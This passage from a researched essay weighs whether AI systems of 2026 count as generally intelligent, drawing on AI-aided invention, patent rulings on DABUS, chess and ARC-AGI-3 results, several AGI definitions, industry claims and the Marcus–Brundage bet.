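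All of this resembles Alexander's slightly better jet engine, and the method is similar to the one he described, since Gemini learned from a vast amount of text about existing technology. His prediction about people has held up less well. The mathematician Terence Tao said that tools like AlphaEvolve were giving mathematicians "very useful new capabilities", and companies are paying to use AlphaEvolve. But people can find an invention useful without thinking its inventor is intelligent, so neither fact shows that anyone changed their mind about the inventor.

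### A drug that AI helped to design

Hornby, Globus and colleagues (2006) concluded from their work on the satellite antenna that evolutionary design could help wherever engineers had a fast and accurate simulator. No simulator can reliably predict whether a new drug will help patients, so the final test has to be a clinical trial.

The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine has taken rentosertib, a drug meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, as far as the final stage of trials. The disease scars the lungs, and half of untreated patients die within two to three years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company developed the drug.

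| Stage | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target in the body | Ranked proteins using patient data and scientific literature, and put one called TNIK first | Chose the disease and the data, and limited the search to one broad class of proteins |
| Designing a molecule | Generated structures that might block TNIK | Chose which part of TNIK to aim at and how the molecule should attach to it |
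| Testing | | Made the selected compounds and tested them in cells, animals and volunteers |

Before the AI chose TNIK as a target, scientists had already linked it to several processes involved in scarring, and other groups had made molecules that blocked it, but nobody had studied it as a target for treating this disease. The project's first compounds blocked TNIK well but dissolved poorly, and liver tests suggested that the body would break them down too quickly. A further round of design and testing led to rentosertib. The process took about 18 months, from the search for a target to the choice of a drug candidate.

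*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients took either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on the placebo.

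These results are encouraging but weak. The trial mainly tested safety, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the true difference in lung capacity could be anywhere from about zero to 250 millilitres. The quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in a phase III trial had received rentosertib. Trials at this stage are usually large enough to show whether a treatment works. A failure would not show that the AI contributed nothing, because many drugs designed entirely by people also fail. So far the clearest benefit of AI is speed. In *AI Meets IPF*, the developers report that Insilico takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to choosing a candidate, compared with an industry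 average of two and a half to four years.

### Who may be named as the inventor

The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler has tried to have a machine legally recognised as an inventor. He applied in many countries for patents on a food container with a fractal surface and a light that flickers in a pattern meant to attract attention. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of both and said he had not invented them himself.

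Most courts turned Thaler down. In 2022 a US appeals court ruled that an inventor must be human, because the patent statute calls an inventor an "individual". The UK Supreme Court also rejected DABUS as an inventor in December 2023. An Australian judge accepted it in 2021, but a higher court reversed the decision the next year. South Africa did grant a patent, but its patent office checks only that the paperwork is in order. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed Thaler to name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to produce the invention.

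The British and American judges were interpreting statutes, and they took Thaler's account as given without investigating whether DABUS had come up with the container and the light. Their rulings therefore do not settle whether DABUS invented both things unaided, and neither would a ruling in his favour. The same distinction between formal credit and actual contribution arises with the authorship of papers.

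The US Patent and Trademark Office's current guidance, issued in November 2025, treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. The test is whether a person conceived the invention, which means forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in one's mind. The guidance replaced a 2024 version, under which the test was whether a person made a significant contribution to an invention developed with AI.

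Koza credits genetic programming with creating his controllers, but the patent names him and two colleagues, so the names on a patent can reveal little about a machine's role. Today's rules would give the three of them a reason to emphasise their own part, because a US patent is valid only if it has a human inventor. Under these rules, an invention made entirely by a machine could also no longer meet Koza's first criterion by qualifying for a US patent, however original it was.

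### Whether people also generate and filter

The remaining objection is that a system has not really invented anything if it produces huge numbers of candidates and keeps the ones that pass a test. This resembles the brute-force objection to Deep Blue, and it would also count against some celebrated human inventors. In the early 1900s, Paul Ehrlich's laboratory tested hundreds of arsenic compounds to find a treatment for syphilis. The one that worked, number 606, became the first effective modern drug for the disease. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all creative thought depends on blind variation followed by selection.

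Campbell's claim is hard to test, because people may discard most of their bad ideas without noticing. But even if he was right, inventors differ in how good their guesses are before any filtering. Koza's programs changed circuits at random, whereas AlphaEvolve's language models draw on a great deal of knowledge about programming. In a test described in the AlphaEvolve technical report, DeepMind kept the same evaluator but used only a small language model and got worse results, so the results depended on the quality of the guesses as well as the filtering.

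A more serious difference is that people supplied the test in each of these cases. NASA specified the antenna's performance, Google's engineers decided which calculations to speed up, and Insilico chose the disease. When Frank Whittle began thinking about jet propulsion in the late 1920s, nobody had given him a scoring rule for jet engines. He wanted aircraft to fly faster and higher than propellers and piston engines allowed. He saw that this required a different kind of engine, whereas a program that scored propellers would have kept improving propellers.

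This is a good reason to deny that AlphaEvolve has done what Whittle did, but not to deny that it invents. Many engineers spend their careers meeting specifications that somebody else wrote, and we call them inventors when they find a new way to do it. It is fairer to compare AlphaEvolve with the people who have made jet engines slightly better every year since Whittle.

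## One system skilled in many fields

Alexander's third candidate was a single machine that could perform several feats already achieved by different machines. Most of the famous successes had come from specialized systems, such as Deep Blue in chess and EMI in music. In September 2024 Alexander suspected that a single AI could already do poetry, chess, mathematics and music. His list is close to the tasks in Turing's sample conversation of 1950, which included a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem.

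### What counts as the same AI

The strictest reading of "the same AI" is one set of weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, working without outside help. A looser reading allows tools. A language model can play superhuman chess by running the chess program Stockfish, but the skill is Stockfish's. The model deserves more credit when it writes the tool itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote a maze-solving program during a test by the ARC Prize foundation.

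The loosest reading of "one system" counts everything one company has built. By that standard, Google has had a system that plays chess and writes poetry for years, but AlphaZero, which plays the chess, cannot write, and few people would call a range of products one intelligence. The distinction between one model and several also matters for OpenAI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI credited its Navier–Stokes proof to an unreleased model more capable than Astra, and that Astra only helped to formalise and check the result.

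### The four fields in late 2026

Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a good model to check, because its launch prompted prominent claims that AGI had arrived.

The best measure of its chess is ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. Language models receive the position and the moves so far, and reply with a move. They play each other and several chess programs of known strength, including some that imitate human players at particular levels. A model that attempts an illegal move gets one more try and forfeits if it fails again. The ratings approximate those on the chess website Lichess.

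| Player | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium reasoning) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| Program that moves at random | | 400 (fixed) | | 2,003 |
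| GPT-5.5 (high) | April 2026 | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 148 | 33 to 262 | 83 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |

Astra's rating corresponds to roughly 1760 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. That is the level of a respectable club player, far below a grandmaster's 2500 or so. According to ChessBenchLLM, the conversion is rough, and the models would probably do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting their weaknesses.

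The table also suggests that Alexander's claim was premature. His essay was partly about o1, which OpenAI had code-named Strawberry, and the full version of o1 has a lower rating than a program that moves at random. So does GPT-4, whose poetry he called passable. GPT-4's first attempt at a move was illegal about one time in eight, which must have lost it many games. The exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older model that plays like a decent amateur, but it was much weaker than GPT-4 at mathematics. Alexander's example of machine mathematics was AlphaGeometry, a separate system. In 2024, machines could do all four things, but probably no single model could do them all well.

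Astra is far stronger at mathematics than at chess. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. Models can usually run code during that test, so the score may reflect Astra's performance with tools.

The evidence for poetry comes from older models. Many readers could not tell GPT-4.5's verse from a poet's, and GPT-5.2's came close to human work when the model had guidance on form. Astra can probably do as well, although models can improve at mathematics without improving at poetry. Musical ability is the least certain. The blind listening tests used finished songs, which people usually make with dedicated generators such as Suno, so they don't test whether a general-purpose model can compose. A model that can use such a generator would meet the looser standard.

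Astra therefore clearly passes in mathematics, passes at an amateur level in chess, probably passes in poetry, and remains unproven in music. Very few people could match it across all four. Alexander never said how good the machine had to be at each, and the same omission has been a problem for attempts to define AGI.

### Why breadth became the standard

By 2017 specialised systems had beaten people at chess, Go and a test of classifying pictures, but none had a wide range of skills. Béchard argues in Scientific American that the concept of AGI emerged from people raising the standard each time a machine met it.

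The history of the term only partly supports him. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, traces it to a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, which soon fell into obscurity. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in the early 2000s while working on a book with the computer scientist Ben Goertzel and others. They wanted a name for systems that could handle a wide range of problems, unlike the single-task programs then in fashion. They believed in machine intelligence and were setting themselves a harder goal, well before AlphaGo. Turing's test had already demanded breadth, since the interrogator could ask about almost anything.

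A machine's breadth is separate from its skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that many people now use "AGI" to mean a machine that surpasses humans, or even one that is conscious.

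### Three ways to define AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind published their "Levels of AGI" framework in 2023. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that it separates depth, meaning performance on particular tasks, from breadth. Performance levels run from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, to "superhuman", better than everyone, with levels in between that start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. The chess program Stockfish is at the top level for depth but is still narrow. The framework replaces the question of whether AGI has arrived with the more useful question of how well a system performs and over what range of tasks.

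In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others proposed scoring AI systems out of 100, with 100 meaning AGI. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, defines AGI as an AI that at least matches the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. The score is the total from ten areas of ability, each worth up to 10 points. These areas are based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-tested account of how human mental abilities are organised.

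| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system could score 90% for speed, earning nine points, and be unable to retain anything new from one session to the next, yet still reach a total of 89 with full marks everywhere else. Reynolds doubts that such a system would be generally intelligent.

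A framework that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 avoids this by not letting strengths make up for weaknesses. It also lists ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, but according to Kahn a model must at least match the median person in all of them. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Existing tests for five of the ten faculties were so weak that DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for better ones. The rule is demanding, since many people would fall below the median in at least one faculty.

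The French computer scientist François Chollet argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how many it has. A programmer can make a machine very good at a known task by supplying enough rules, data or computing power, as IBM did with Deep Blue, but that skill shows little about how the machine would cope with an unfamiliar task. On this view, Alexander's four fields are a poor test because people have published enormous amounts of poetry, chess, mathematics and music for a model to learn from.

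### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet released the first version of his own test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a hidden rule changes them, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People usually see the rule within seconds. The ARC Prize foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the test series and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

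A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. According to ARC Prize, the best entry in that year's competition scored 24% at a cost of 20 cents per task. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%, without such a tight limit on cost.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, discover the goal and learn how the game works. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error scores poorly. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives early scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's.

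Within a few months, Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the program that connects a model to the test. The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI had complained about this setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, and it also dropped the oldest part of the history once the total passed 175,000 characters. With its reasoning retained and older material summarised instead of deleted, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

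ARC Prize then tested Astra with the standard harness and with an adapter that preserved its reasoning. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The adapter lets Astra remember what it has worked out, but does not contain solutions to the games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings, so most of the difference between the two models must come from the models themselves. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. If the other games are about as hard, even Astra's lower score is above the human average.

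The result surprised ARC Prize, whose *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an earlier expectation that machines would need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000, enough to pay human testers for nearly 1,500 attempts before bonuses.

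ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not be proof, so it was not changing its standard. It treated the test as necessary but not sufficient for AGI. It also believes that a future AGI should solve the games with the standard harness, which neither Astra nor, by November, GPT-6.2 had done. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, but its fuller results, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, give 70.3% with the standard harness.

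The games are also much simpler than the world, with fixed rules and definite goals, which is a good reason to want another test. The foundation's plans for one are more debatable. It is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI helps to build better AI. Most people have never helped to build an AI, and many rarely innovate. A test that ordinary people would fail could no longer show whether a machine learns as well as they do.

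### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly beforehand, he was vaguer, saying he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. OpenAI's launch posts did not use the term AGI.

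Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dropped the qualifications and wrote, "AGI has arrived," without defining the term. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay the same day calling for extreme caution.

Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March, on a podcast whose host proposed testing for it by whether an AI could build a technology company worth a billion dollars. Huang said it could, but noted that the company would not have to stay that valuable. In the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. TechSpot reports that he has also called the milestone senseless.

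Gary Marcus replied that Huang's September post offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped to write the October 2025 definition but now pointed to ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, some of which look superhuman. But Marcus had agreed to those tasks before the definition appeared, so he did not invent them in response to Astra. A fairer criticism is that he has endorsed two standards of very different difficulty. He was right about Huang's post, which nobody could check without knowing what Huang meant.

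AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, responded by comparing Astra with tests proposed over the decades. It had to cite evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain. The list also includes the coffee test, which requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. A high score on FrontierMath has little bearing on either of these. AGI Society concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

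### The case that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made this claim long before Astra. They argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived with the language models of the time, because these could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task. To predict the next word in any text, a model has to learn a good deal about the world as well as grammar, and a user can then ask it about almost anything. Language is more separate from other abilities in people, some of whom lose their speech to brain damage but can still play chess or compose music.

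This argument establishes breadth but sets a very low bar for skill. GPT-4 could answer a request for a chess move, but the move was often illegal.

In February 2026 four academics proposed a higher standard in *Nature*. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test experiments). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their starting point, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They think we should judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. By that standard current models have provided more evidence than we demand of most people.

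Much of the commentary answers objections. Critics say that intelligence needs a body, but Chen and colleagues reply that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio. Critics also say that models have no goals of their own, and Chen and colleagues answer that an oracle could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. They respond to the objection that models invent facts by noting that people have false memories too.

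Philosophers who discussed the commentary on Daily Nous were mostly unconvinced. Daniel Story noticed that the commentary defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as bias towards humans. If controlling a body is a cognitive task, the alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. Leaving movement out of the definition could avoid this problem, but the omission would need a justification.

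Tim Maudlin revived Block's imaginary table of stored replies to argue that behaviour alone cannot show whether a machine is intelligent. He said that judging people by their behaviour is reasonable because we already know they have human brains. Someone who knows that a shop sells realistic wax apples should look harder before concluding that an apple there is real. Maudlin is right that a machine's origins are relevant, but they only raise the amount of behavioural evidence we should ask for, unless no amount would be enough. When asked, Maudlin said that output alone could not persuade him.

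### Learning and reliability

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. In his view, it would be smaller than a person's mind, have read less, and still learn and reason better. This standard is higher than human ability, but it is fair to compare language models with children, who learn to speak from far fewer words.

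Chen and colleagues answer that someone who takes ten years to master chess plays just as well as someone who takes one. The two are equally skilled, but Chollet would say that the faster learner is more intelligent, so the example assumes what he denies, that equal skill means equal intelligence. Astra's results are a better answer because it learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people, which shows that a system can learn efficiently after inefficient training. The objection still applies to how Astra acquired that ability.

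Another objection is that models do not keep learning once their training ends. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Brockman thinks it matters little whether a system stores memories in its weights or in a file of notes, and says that notes have worked surprisingly well. Results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support him, because preserving earlier reasoning was enough for near-perfect play. But each game is short, while a new employee has to build on months of experience.

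How much the inability to form lasting memories matters depends on the definition of general intelligence. A person with severe amnesia can still reason and talk about many subjects, and we would normally still consider that person generally intelligent. But the same person would struggle in most jobs, so the inability matters more under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work.

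Reliability matters for the same reason. The scores AGI Society collected include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. An assistant who failed a quarter of routine tasks might still be clever, but an employer would need someone to check the work. OpenAI's error figures also need care because, according to The Next Web, archived copies of its launch post show Astra's rate of invented facts changing from 4.2% to 2% and back.

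Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, has used Astra and told Musser that he could do everything it does, only more slowly. He still thinks it lacks a creative spark. A system that could do whatever Goertzel can do, but faster, would satisfy most of the definitions above.

### How money affects the argument

Fortune (2026) reported that after Huang's announcement, Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did, since Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and his post credited Nvidia's chips and promised that 400,000 more were on the way. Those who deny that AGI has arrived can have interests too. ARC Prize exists to measure the gap between machines and people, so it would lose much of its purpose if the gap closed. Its case is more credible because it published both of Astra's scores and had said in advance what the scores would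 not prove.

For years, the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tied the largest sums to AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, it received rights only to the technology OpenAI developed before reaching AGI, and OpenAI's board would reportedly decide when that had happened. Kahn cites a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That definition measures commercial success, so a very profitable narrow system might satisfy it.

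Under the October 2025 revision, as OpenAI (2025) described it, OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. Microsoft would also keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and it could use OpenAI's models until 2032 whether or not AGI had arrived. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which explains why they wanted a panel. The companies later confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached had not changed, but they did not publish the definition.

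On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed OpenAI's main incentive to declare AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. When Brockman spoke of AGI in September, a declaration would no longer have ended the payments, so the old clause cannot explain his enthusiasm, although he still had a new product to sell.

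## A bet that fixed ten tasks in advance

Outsiders cannot check whether a machine has met OpenAI and Microsoft's unpublished definition of AGI. People who disagree about AI can avoid this problem by agreeing on public conditions beforehand, as Kapor and Kurzweil did for the Turing test. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage did the same for general intelligence in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, expected rapid progress.

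### The terms

Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will then give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Someone who cared only about the money would need a better than 91% chance of winning to take Brundage's side (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Marcus and Brundage explained that the odds reflected Brundage's confidence, not any doubt on Marcus's part. They also promised to donate their own sums whatever happens, so the result decides only who picks the charities. In an early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, Marcus had an 83% chance of winning.

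The two men agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality, which makes the list close to a sufficient test. They did not say that a generally intelligent machine must pass it, so a score of five would not show that a machine lacks general intelligence.

Ten completely separate systems would not count. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some extent, since people also have to study screenplays before they can write a good one. Marcus and Brundage suggested a limit of about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide the bet, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if necessary. The judges are supposed to consider what is technically feasible, so they can give AI credit for a task that nobody has attempted.

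Four of the tasks go back at least to 2022, when Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet that Wadhwa (2022) described in Fortune. The film task then only required a machine to explain accurately what was going on. By 2024 the machine also had to know when to laugh and to summarise the plot without spoilers. Marcus made the task about novels easier to judge by dropping a demand for "real understanding". He and Brundage left out a cooking task because it depended on progress in robotics. Marcus could revise his list until someone accepted a bet on it, but now he needs Brundage's agreement to change it.

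### The ten tasks in December 2026

Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and said he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, marked him correct and suggested that AI could perhaps do the reading task. It also recorded Brundage's forecast that something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" would exist by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* on 2 September 2026 that the number of tasks solved was "approximately zero".

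That tally is now probably too low. In the table, "disputed" means that reasonable judges could decide either way.

| Task | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered questions about a 44-minute silent film, but a famous old one | Disputed |
| 2. Reliably answer questions about a new novel | Perhaps possible by the end of 2025, and models have improved since | Probably met |
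| 3. Write biographies and obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, without obvious inventions | Models write fluently, but OpenAI's own figures show that Astra still invents some facts | Disputed |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Claude models finished two Pokémon games, and Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 | Disputed, but close |
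| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | ScientistTwo invented no references, but it was citing scientific papers, not cases | Disputed |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Claude wrote 13 million lines that passed Lean's checks, but ordinary software has no comparable check | Disputed |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Machine prose has done well in blind tests, but only in short passages | Unmet |
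| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The same tests, which say little about a whole script | Unmet |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The theorems of autumn 2026 | Disputed |
| 10. Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups | Probably met |

The evidence on video games is mixed. A forecaster writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June the newer Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which the forecaster thought was close to what a typical ten-year-old would need. But both games are old and have plenty of guides online, and the task calls for new ones. At the card game Slay the Spire, AI agents won six of ten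 runs on the easiest setting and none of 21 runs two levels up, even with software built for that game. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it. Astra's later success on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of quick learning, though those games are much simpler than most that people buy.

The task about scientific discovery depends on what the judges accept as science. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was surely as great an achievement as much Nobel-winning work, but there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about where the method came from. The 2024 chemistry prize went partly to two of the people behind AlphaFold, not to the program. Ross King, who helps run a challenge to build an AI that makes a prize-worthy discovery by 2050, told Scientific American it was "almost certain" that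 AI would become good enough. Nobel laureates interviewed for Times Higher Education's *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* were more doubtful. One, Stefan Hell, compared an AI working without people to the Vikings, who reached America before Columbus but did not change the world. Someone would still have to recognise that the AI was right, confirm its finding in a laboratory and make its importance known. His objection is partly about fame, but the task also requires a discovery to be "paradigm-shifting", and it may take years to know whether it is.

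### Turning published proofs into formal ones

Mathematicians leave many steps out of a published proof because their colleagues can fill them in. Anyone who formalises the proof has to supply every step and define every term in the theorem precisely. If the paper relies on decades of earlier work that nobody has formalised, they have to formalise that work too.

The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how the task was set up. He discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, and Marcus and Brundage then published a softer version. The proofs must cite only results and definitions already in formal libraries, or that can be traced back to those libraries by reading no more than N further pages. The machine must succeed on all 20 such papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. Marcus and Brundage left N "TBA" and gave the judges the final say.

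Two days after Marcus put the tally at about zero, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete formal proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and relied on a great deal of earlier mathematics. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a human effort to formalise a more modern proof since 2024, congratulated Anthropic in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026). He noted that the theorem was the last item on a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalise, which had served as a benchmark for 20 years.

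Buzzard also checked that the code ran. As he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), his own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. To show why people still have to read the formal statement, he gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept that version as a meaningful statement but will never accept a proof of it.

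The second formalisation was much larger. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The classification lists every finite simple group: 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles, totalling roughly 15,000 pages. On 26 October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced that dozens of AI agents had formalised it in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines of code. The work exposed many small mistakes in the published arguments and departed from them more seriously in 34 cases. One of these departures avoided a problem in the published proof of a major step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

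Checking Axiom's statement means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. A faulty definition would probably leave a real group off the list, and the theorem would then be false and impossible to prove.

Both projects were harder than the amended task in one way, because the machines had to build much of the background that Marcus and Brundage expected to be available in libraries. But the companies chose the theorems themselves, and they succeeded with two, while the task requires 20 out of 20. A system that succeeded with 95% of papers would get all 20 right only about 36% of the time. People were also more involved in the second project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin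 and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and describes an initial plan that they gave the agents. If the four core contributors alone worked full-time for the 24 days, they used more than the suggested ten person-weeks.

These objections are more about how the companies ran their projects than about what AI can do with an ordinary paper. The judges are supposed to consider what is feasible, so they would probably accept that AI can already do this task, but a test on 20 papers they chose themselves would be more convincing. Such a test is also getting easier to set. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, so many more papers in that field now depend on results that a machine can look up.

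Some experts in formalisation have already discounted the usefulness of the Fermat proof, though not the ability it shows. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, call it impressive but expect the code to have "little ongoing value". Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so they think the point of formalising it was to give mathematicians something to build on. They mention an earlier case in which a company's AI formalised a result about packing spheres, and the human team found it easier to start again than to clean up the code. Marcus and Brundage ask only for a proof that a computer can check, so one with messy code would still count.

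### Tasks that most people cannot do

One reader complained below the published terms that the tasks about books, screenplays and discoveries demanded far more than AGI and were "verging on 'super' intelligence", and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. Marcus and Brundage had anticipated part of this complaint. They wrote that one might expect ordinary adults to do four of the tasks, that two required expert ability, and that four tested the limits of the most proficient people.

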